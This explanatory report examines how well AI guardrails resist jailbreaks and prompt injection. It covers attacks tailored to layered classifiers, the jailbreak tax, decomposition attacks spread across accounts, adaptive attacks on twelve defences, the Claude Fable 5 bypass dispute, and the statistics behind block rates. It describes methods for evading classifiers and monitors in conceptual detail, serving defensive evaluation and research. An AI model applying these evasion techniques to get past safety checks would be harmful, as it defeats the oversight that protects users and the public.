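The most successful standard attack overall used persuasion techniques to paraphrase each request up to 40 times. It defeated most of the published classifiers, with a success rate of 84 percent on ClearHarm against one of them. The pipeline built on Gemma 2 stopped it completely on ClearHarm, so McKenzie and colleagues designed an attack for that pipeline's layers.

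| Attack on ClearHarm | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Model alone | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | Gemma 2 pipeline | 0% |
| Designed for layers, with feedback on which component blocked | Gemma 2 pipeline | 71% |
| Designed for layers, prepared on a substitute pipeline | Gemma 2 pipeline | 33% |

Someone who reported only the first two rows could have claimed a block rate of 100 percent. That rate depended on the choice of requests as well as the attack, because the paraphrasing attack succeeded on 12 percent of StrongREJECT, whose requests are more ambiguous. The layered attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $1,000, while the version prepared on a substitute took 15 hours and cost about $30. Neither cost includes the researchers' earlier trials.

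The substitute pipeline used a different base model, Qwen3, and much simpler instructions, yet a third of requests still succeeded. This is evidence that classifiers of different origin miss some of the same attacks. However, the researchers saved time by checking candidates against the target's individual components, so the 33 percent comes from an attacker with slightly more access than the description suggests. The 71 percent is the best of four candidates. The output classifiers checked only finished responses, and McKenzie and colleagues expect that the transferred attack would fail against a classifier that checks the reply as the model writes it. They also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by examining components separately, so the problem isn't confined to small open models.

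### What the attacker can learn about each layer

McKenzie and colleagues arrange threat models for layered systems in a grid. One side of the grid is opacity, meaning whether the attacker can see inside a component or gets only its verdict. The other is separability, which has three levels:

| Level | What the attacker can do | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Run each component alone | A company offers its filter as a separate service, or the attacker builds a substitute |
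| Semi-separable | Query only the whole system, but tell which component blocked | Refusals differ in wording or arrive after different delays |
| Inseparable | See only the system's final result | All blocks look alike from outside |

The 71 percent result assumes the middle level, where the attacker sees only verdicts. A combination lock shows why separability matters. Three dials with 100 positions each have a million combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click needs at most 300 tries. Layers are less independent than dials, since tailoring a prompt to one layer can make it less effective against another, but being able to work on them separately reduces the number of tries for the same reason.

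Besides making refusals look alike, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to run every request through all the stages, even if an early one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage did. Preventing transfer is harder. They suggest keeping the safeguard models and their close relatives out of public releases and moderation services, and building them from private data or a private base model. This secrecy can make an attack harder, but it doesn't remove any prompt from the overlap.

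### Whether passing every layer spoils the answer

A prompt contorted enough to pass every layer might also confuse the model, which would help the defender. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality a jailbreak tax. McKenzie and colleagues saw something like this when they tried their layered attack on the unprotected model, where it did worse than plain paraphrasing.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. The questions were harmless, so the models would answer them without a jailbreak too, and the researchers could compare the two scores:

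relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

They tried ten ways of asking for each combination and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1 percent (20.4 percentage points) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7 percent (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. More capable models were better at decoding the ciphers, which explains much of the difference.

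The average for Opus 4.6 includes one large loss. Accuracy fell from 97.0 to 73.2 percent on questions about planning DNA cloning, but by about five points or less on each of the other four benchmarks. An attacker cares about how much help the model can still give, and the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored a Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was not jailbroken on all five benchmarks.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average accuracy loss across all of them is a poor guide to how much accuracy a successful attacker would lose. Among those that often did get past, some complex ciphers reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack, an automated search for text that evades the classifier, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2 percent. It evaded the classifier on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model.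 An attacker who could choose would use that attack. The prompts that best evaded the classifier did no more damage to the answers than the rest.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as a research agent on biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40 percent. However, the researchers had not thoroughly adapted the attacks to this setting, and the agent often stopped using the cipher, which a real monitor could have noticed. The study also covers only Claude models and relies on the assumption that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety argument should not rely on jailbreaks making the model worse, and the results of their strongest attack support this conclusion, at least for single questions.

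### From single exchanges to sessions

The definition of G covers one prompt and one response, but attackers usually try more than once, and honest users also send more than one request. Pfister and colleagues therefore use the session as the unit in their threat model, D-SEC. A session is a sequence of prompts and replies, in which each prompt can depend on the replies so far. D-SEC treats attackers and honest users as separate populations and measures a different rate for each:

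- **Attacker failure rate:** the share of attack sessions in which no attack succeeds.
- **Session completion rate:** the share of honest sessions in which the system blocks nothing.

The developer then chooses the defence D with the highest value of

V(D) = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

where the two rates can serve as security and usefulness, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to honest users. A system that blocks everything has perfect security and no usefulness. With three defences there are 256 possible rules for turning their verdicts into a decision, few enough to try them all. For some values of λ, the best rule for the password game lay between blocking when any defence objected and blocking only when all of them did.

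False positives affect a larger share of sessions than of individual requests. If a system wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests, independently of one another, a session of 20 harmless requests has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one block. Defences can also degrade the answers they allow, which neither percentage measures. Pfister and colleagues found that strict instructions to the main model made its answers shorter and changed their content even when it refused nothing.

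Sessions also give the defender more evidence, because an attacker often triggers several flags before finding a prompt that works. The system can therefore end a session after a set number of flags. In the password game, ending it after three flags stopped 75 percent of the attacks that none of the defences had caught individually. If false positives were independent, as in the example above, only about 1 honest session in 7,500 would reach three flags. But false positives cluster, just as misses do. A caretaker who asks about cleaning products all afternoon is much more likely to collect three flags than someone planning a holiday. The researchers estimated the effect on honest users from artificial sessions, assembled at random from 60 borderline prompts, so their estimate is weak evidence about users like the caretaker.

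### Requests split into harmless parts

Ending a session achieves little if the attacker can start another, and some attacks never trigger a flag. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that are harmless on their own and combines the answers elsewhere. In the museum example, the final quiz answer might be a word made from the initials of three painters. A visitor could ask who painted each picture, get three harmless replies, and work out the forbidden word from them. To detect this, the harm judge would have to compare the original request with all the replies together, which the definition of G doesn't provide for.

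In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers can get around refusals by splitting a question into parts. They used 50 difficult biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse. A weak open model split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and assembled an answer. Alone, the weak model did about as well as guessing. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly and 18.7 percent under the best conventional jailbreak. Splitting raised this to 50.6 percent. For models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks worked about as well as splitting, or better. Stronger refusals therefore make splitting more attractive to an attacker relative to ordinary jailbreaks.

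Checking requests one at a time hardly helped. Brown and colleagues measured how often a classifier scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard safety classifier achieved 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

The researchers then gave the defender a memory for each user, which kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts. A model examined them together whenever a new one arrived. This raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller trained classifier. An attacker could still raise the false-positive rate by mixing in many harmless requests. The method also assumes that the company can trace every request to the same person.

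### When the company cannot link the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, drop that assumption and distinguish the requests that a company can link to one another from the requests whose answers end up with the same person. An assistant receives the same messages whether three museum visitors each ask about one painting or one visitor asks about all three from unconnected phones, but only the single visitor learns the quiz answer. A classifier, probe or output filter that works from those messages therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, however accurate it is.

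The defender can still block some requests for a necessary part of the task and accept the harm to honest users who want the same thing. Assume that the attacker makes one attempt, and that nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from matching honest ones. Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee across all the tasks is

1 − B/D

where B is the expected number of matching honest requests that the defender blocks, and D is the number that it would have to block to stop every attack. The rate is zero once B reaches D. Their example has 91 tasks made up of 365 parts, with one honest request for each part. Blocking one part of each task stops them all, so D is 91, and complete protection costs 24.9 percent of the matching honest requests.

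Whether blocking a quarter of these requests is acceptable depends on how common they are. If they make up 1 percent of honest traffic, blocking a quarter of them adds only about 0.25 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, but everyone affected is someone who does that kind of work. The calculation also assumes that the attacker never retries. Suppose a task has four parts and each request has an independent 50 percent chance of passing. An attacker with one attempt per part completes the task 6 percent of the time, and one with five attempts per part completes it 88 percent of the time.

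Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on programming tasks that models refuse when asked to do the whole task. They allowed the defender to block at most 1 percent of matching honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. One was adapted from *TwinGate* (2026), a defence for traffic that a company cannot trace to users. It compares each request with similar earlier ones from everybody. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Only 262 of 491 candidate tasks could be completed from separately permitted parts, and the main test used only 91 for which the researchers had enough matching honest requests.

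Account history can help if it differs between honest users and attackers. If honest users who request a certain kind of code have long-standing accounts and attackers have to use new ones, the company can block the new accounts with little effect on honest users. This no longer works if honest users also arrive through new accounts, or if the attacker can keep retrying. Sun and colleagues therefore look for protection outside the text of the requests, for instance in reliable links between accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy for honest users, and still don't show whether several verified customers are sharing what they learn.

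## What a block rate measures and what it leaves out

Companies often sum up a guarded system's protection in one sentence, such as "our safeguards block 99 percent of attacks". To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know which attacks the testers used, how many tries each attack got, who judged the replies, how many harmless requests the system blocked at the same setting, and which version of the system was tested. The testers decide most of these things, and their choices can produce very different figures for the same system.

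### Which attacks, and who chooses them

Suppose the museum tests its quiz assistant with 1,000 attempts to get the answers, using four disguises. The guardrails stop three of the disguises every time and never stop the fourth. Two testers put together different sets of attacks:

| Disguise | First test set | Second test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the quiz's author | 600 | 250 | 100% |
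| Asking for a bedtime story | 300 | 250 | 100% |
| Asking in another language | 90 | 250 | 100% |
| Writing backwards | 10 | 250 | 0% |
| **Block rate for the whole set** | **99%** | **75%** | |

A block rate is a weighted average. If wᵢ is the share of the test set that uses disguise i, and bᵢ is the share of those attacks that the system stops, then

block rate = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + w₄b₄

The tester decides how much each kind of attack counts toward the block rate. A visitor who has discovered that writing backward gets past the defence will use only that method, and the system will block none of that visitor's attacks, whichever test set the museum used.

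The average block rate is the right figure for a filter against random faults. Bits in a computer's memory sometimes flip by accident, and a circuit that corrects 99 percent of these errors will keep correcting about that share, because the errors don't change in response to the circuit. Spam is an intermediate case. Spammers reword their messages to get past filters, but they send them in bulk, and each one that arrives does little harm, so a filter that removes 99 percent of someone's spam is nearly as useful as one that removes all of it. But someone looking for dangerous help can concentrate on whatever the guardrails miss, and may need only one method that works.

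### How many tries

Even an attacker who cannot find a better method can repeat a poor one. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chance P of success, the attacker therefore needs ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) tries, rounded up.

| Block rate per try | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
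| 90% | 7 | 29 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 |

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the table shows only the scale of the problem. A program can send 299 messages in minutes if nothing stops it, but having to send that many is a serious obstacle if the company closes an account after a few flagged messages and the attacker has trouble opening new ones.

The block rate also depends on how testers count repeated tries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, a tester who sends each attack once will report a block rate of about 99 percent, but the rate falls to about 90 percent if the tester sends each attack ten times and counts it as blocked only when all ten tries fail.

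### The judge and the harmless requests

High block rates are very sensitive to the harm judge's mistakes. If a system gives no harmful answers to 1,000 attacks, but the judge wrongly counts 1 percent of the replies as harmful, the measured block rate is 99 percent. A second system that gives 20 harmful answers to the same attacks also gets 99 percent if a different judge misses half of them.

An automated judge is more likely to make errors when a program searches for attacks that raise the judge's score. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are machine-learning models, which adversarial inputs can fool. The search may then find text that scores high but contains no harmful help. To rule this out, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

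People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic decided that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. When a system hands blocked requests to a weaker model, people can also easily credit the wrong model with the answer.

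That switching also interfered with legitimate testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. A block rate measured with safeguards this strict would probably fall if the developer loosened them to let ordinary work through.

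### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public, so its release depended on the safeguards working.

Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got around them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

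The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complains that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert and the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for repairs instead and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

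Moussouris does not think this was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and confirm that the fix works, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. According to Fortune (2026), she thinks the technique was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using it. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". The signatures are weaker evidence about the report itself, because Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read it.

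Anthropic tested the same point directly and found that three other models, including the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models asked to reproduce the exploit demonstration did so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

People on the government's side disagreed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the shutdown would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said that other companies' models posed less risk than Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without these safeguards too dangerous for the public. If users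 could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable might be dangerous for the same reason.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not show what the same technique could have obtained with harder targets, which a government worried about Mythos would want to know. But no public evidence shows that the technique obtained anything more dangerous.

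The dispute also depends on what the safeguards were supposed to block. In a later description of its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. It considers finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find low-risk, but still blocks a large fraction of these requests as a precaution. It aims to block the automatic generation of exploits. By these rules, most of what Moussouris describes was acceptable or borderline, and the single exploit demonstration is the strongest evidence of a failure. Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks because the industry had not agreed on one.

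### What "over 99 percent" covered

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model might give information too limited to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure is Anthropic's own, as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

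The block rate covers one known technique, and was measured after Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise it. Anthropic's announcement does not state how many cases were tested, how much their wording and code varied, or who judged the results. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the classifier missed cases at random, so that repeating a request would eventually work, or always misses a few kinds of code.

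The block rate for the Amazon technique does not cover other techniques, or versions of this one rewritten to get past the new classifier. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from an existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 when it launched. Hall's employer, 0DIN, pays people for finding jailbreaks and sells a scanning tool, so it has an interest in such results. Even so, the block rate does not show whether those 11 still worked in July.

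Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The testing covered more than one technique, but the finding is an overall judgement without a rate, and it applies equally to the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got around.

A high block rate isn't clearly good news if the classifier also blocks defensive work. A developer who wants a bug repaired may send much the same request as Amazon's researchers did. Blocking it counts as a success if the tester calls the request an attack, and as a false positive if the tester calls it ordinary work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new classifier sends defensive work to a weaker model. Anthropic had conceded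 that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more.

The July figure may also be out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifiers in August, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. Only a new test would show whether the figure still holds for the newer model.

### Guardrails on newly written prompts

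Public collections of known attacks are convenient for testing guardrails, but developers can also train their guardrails on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of such training in ten publicly available guardrail models, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed the request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security check.

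All ten models were less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0 to 33.8 percent, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it started from only 56.2 percent.

These are accuracy figures, which also count harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly allows. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that allows almost everything will therefore do much better on the public set, even if it has never learned anything from it. A rough correction is possible from Young's totals, assuming that each guardrail treated harmless prompts the same way in both sets:

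| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated block rate, public attacks | Estimated block rate, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is just as striking after the correction. The drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears, because the model blocked few attacks of either kind and got most of its public score from harmless prompts.

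Young thinks the results may reflect overfitting, where a guardrail has learned the peculiarities of public test sets instead of a general way to recognise harm. Qwen3Guard's result fits this explanation. But the new prompts also differed in style, and Young accepts that this or real differences in ability could explain the drop. A cleaner test would include new prompts in the same style as the old ones. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and its author chose kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some of its labels are debatable. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a company might well want its assistant to answer that.

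Guardrails in the same experiment did not always return a clear verdict, which is another source of variation. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly blocked 49.9 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5 percent. The remaining 38 percent or so presumably drew replies that Young's program could not read as a verdict. In some cases the guardrail answered the harmful request itself. A product that used the same guardrail but treated every unreadable reply as a block would block 87.5 percent of harmful prompts, but it would also block more harmless requests.

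### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Young's prompts were new, but they were still a static test set, written before the test and the same for every guardrail. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, in a study that appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They tested twelve defences, and the originally reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero.

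The researchers' automated attacks repeat a cycle. A program proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the most promising ones to propose better candidates. In one version, a language model proposes the attacks, and training on the scores updates its weights. In another, a language model rewrites the best candidates in each round. A third uses gradients, although the researchers found this kind still unreliable for text. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

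| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Attack success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
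| Signals hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, up to 95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often than the adaptive attack against the same defences. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. On a standard collection of prompt injections, success rates against these two defences were as low as 1 percent. The reported rate on the same collection was 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96 percent of the time.

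An attacker's knowledge of a defence can affect how often attacks succeed, as it did with MELON. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since only injected text could then have caused them. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one who knew exactly how it worked. Keeping such a check secret may give a company some protection, but here it was small.

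More than 500 participants in the researchers' online competition produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They also found 123 against the filters, even under the strictest setting. These counts do not show how often a typical participant succeeded. Together, the participants succeeded on every case in a selected subset, compared with 69 percent for automated search. This collective result matters to a company if attackers share what they find, because others can then use one person's successful attack.

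Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures aren't comparable across defences, because they largely followed each defence's original test procedure. PIGuard's 71 percent therefore does not prove that it is the best filter. The automated attack on the filters had ample computing power and access to each filter's confidence score, which outsiders often cannot see. The researchers tested the defences mostly one at a time, so the rates do not apply to a commercial system with account bans and several layers of defence. However, they report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

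The study is still strong evidence against treating a low success rate on fixed attacks as a measure of robustness. In it, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The researchers suspect that developers had used examples of the known attacks while designing the defences.

### Where block rates are useful

Block rates are much more useful for comparing versions of a system than for measuring its robustness. When Hall ran 0DIN's catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum because the suspension cut the test short, and the counts can't be converted into block rates because Hall does not give the catalogue's size. But the fall is large enough to suggest a real improvement against known techniques. It is weaker evidence of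 improvement against new ones, especially if the newer models' safeguards were developed using the same attacks.

A fixed test set can also reveal damage from an update. Suppose an old version stops 980 of 1,000 attacks and a new one stops 985. The block rate has improved, but comparing the results attack by attack might show that the new version stops 17 attacks the old one missed and misses 12 the old one stopped. Engineers can then look for what caused the 12 new failures, which they could not do if they had tested the two versions on different attacks.

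Many attackers are unskilled and only copy published attacks. For them, the share of known attacks that a system stops is close to the figure that matters, provided the test set resembles what they try. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against these attackers, even though a determined attacker can get past them. Anthropic's July figure is useful in the same limited way. Newspapers had described the Amazon technique, so anyone could try it, and a classifier that stops it nearly every time removes an easy option.

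A company can rule out a guardrail with a very low block rate without trying an adaptive attack. In Young's test, for example, a community version of LlamaGuard blocked only 4.5 percent of harmful prompts. A high block rate is less conclusive, and for guardrails that pass this first check, Young recommends testing on prompts that do not come from public collections. Developers who retrain the guardrail on its failures will need new prompts for the next test.

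## The size of the attack search space and what testing can cover

Developers will never run out of new prompts to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 choices at each position. The number of different strings of 20 tokens, about the length of one sentence, is therefore

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

The 256,000 queries of a standard gradient-based attack cover about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹⁵ of the search space. A computer that had tested a million strings every second since the beginning of the universe would have tested about 4 × 10²³, still less than one in 10⁷⁶ of the possible strings.

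Most of these strings are gibberish, but the rest are too many to test. If only 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10⁴⁰ sentences.

### Longer prompts, conversations, pictures and documents

Real prompts can be far longer than a sentence. For a system that accepts a million tokens at once, the number of full-length inputs is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, compares the input capacity of current systems to a full library shelf of text and concludes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every string that fits.

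A conversation adds choices because the attacker can read each reply before deciding what to send next. A tester who considers only 1,000 possible messages at each of five turns has 10¹⁵ conversations to try, without counting the different replies a model may give to the same message. Other languages and encodings add more possible messages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. Improving the model can therefore add possible attacks that the guardrails cannot check.

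Pictures enlarge the space even faster than text. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million colour values with 256 possible settings each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7.2 million digits. Even if the attacker can change each value by at most 8, a limit used in much of the research on image classifiers, the number of possible versions of one picture has about 3.7 million digits.

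Documents and tool results bring in text the user did not write. An attacker who plants an instruction in one of the caretaker's safety sheets controls only that sheet, which limits the attacker's choices. But the tester also has to consider what the caretaker might ask and which other pages the assistant might open, and in what order, because the same planted text may work in one situation and fail in another.

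While developing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. A test that sends prompts straight to the classifier would miss such a bug, however many prompts it used.

### What the untested part may contain

The tested share of the space is practically zero for every system, so it cannot be used to distinguish strong systems from weak ones. A test can still be useful when it covers such a small share. An opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of 500 million as for one of 5 million. The robustness of a guarded system depends on how many of the untested inputs would succeed as attacks and how an attacker would look for them.

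A system may have no successful attacks against it. If a museum never gives its quiz assistant the answers or any way to look them up, no prompt can extract them, even if 10¹⁰⁰ prompts remain untested. Successful attacks may also be common, in which case a short test will find one.

Successful attacks can be both numerous and rare. Suppose a certain ten-token attack works whatever ten tokens come after it. Then at least 10⁵⁰ of the 20-token strings succeed, but a random 20-token string has only about a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of succeeding. Random testing would almost certainly miss the attack, although a person might think of it in an afternoon.

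A huge search space can protect a secret if wrong guesses reveal nothing about it. A common type of encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nobody can try them all, and a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong key. Guarded language models rarely have this protection, because an attacker can often learn something from a failed attempt or start from an attack that worked on another system.

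### Random search, guided search and feedback

An attacker can search the space of possible inputs by drawing them at random. If the attacker can measure how close an input comes to succeeding, they can instead try small changes to it and keep one that brings it closer.

To see how much this helps, assume that exactly one string of 20 tokens succeeds. The number of tries an attacker needs depends on what each failure reveals:

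| What the attacker learns from each try | Tries needed at most |
|---|---|
| How many tokens are right and in the right place | About 2 million |
| Only whether the whole string succeeds | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Nothing | No number is enough to know |

An attacker who is told how many tokens are correct after each try can work out one position at a time, which takes at most 2 million tries for 20 positions with 100,000 choices each. Scores from real systems are less helpful because the effect of one token depends on the others. But real systems tend to have many successful inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to find a particular one.

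The classifiers that protect commercial systems usually reveal only whether they blocked an input. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, explains that most earlier attack algorithms needed more information, such as the classifier's confidence scores or gradients. If a classifier blocks every attempt, the attacker cannot tell whether a change has made the attack slightly better. The paper also reports that random search failed entirely, even against basic classifiers.

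Even a single verdict gives the attacker some feedback. Someone who plants text in a safety sheet may never learn what the caretaker's assistant did with it, and so has no feedback for improving the attack. They can instead prepare the attack on a substitute system and hope it transfers, as McKenzie and colleagues' attack did for a third of requests.

People also use what they already know to guide a search. In FAR.AI's tests, combinations of known techniques worked far more often when experts guided the choice. A tester who samples the same techniques at random would therefore underestimate a knowledgeable attacker.

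### What a clean run can establish

Random testing does support one exact statement. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from some fixed source, such as a program that writes attacks, and none of them succeeds. If a share p of all the prompts from that source would succeed, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

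n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n.

For 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percent. At that failure rate, another 10,000 prompts from the same source would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one successful attack. So even after a clean run, an attacker with the same budget and source of prompts could still be very likely to succeed. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

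The bound also applies only to the source that the tester sampled. Suppose the museum's test program writes a prompt backwards once in 100,000 times, and every backward prompt gets the quiz answers. A run of 10,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing no backward prompts, in which case the tester reports a failure rate of at most 0.03 percent. That is true for the program, whose prompts succeed 0.001 percent of the time, but a visitor who writes backwards gets the answers every time.

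Prompts that resemble each other weaken the bound further. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 basic attacks in 100 wordings each, and the wordings of each attack tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has something closer to 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

### Constitutional Classifiers against synthetic attacks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful example because both the company and outsiders have searched for weaknesses in them in several ways. They are named after a constitution, a written list of principles that sets out which content is allowed. For instance, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses this list to generate example prompts and answers. Anthropic then varies them by translating them or imitating known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results.

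In February 2025, Anthropic reported a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, including many that worked well on other models and some designed to get around classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers in place. The guarded system therefore blocked 95.6 percent of the attacks, but the model alone blocked 14 percent. The classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the roughly 8,600 attacks that succeeded against the model alone.

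The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 percent. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. This was about 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

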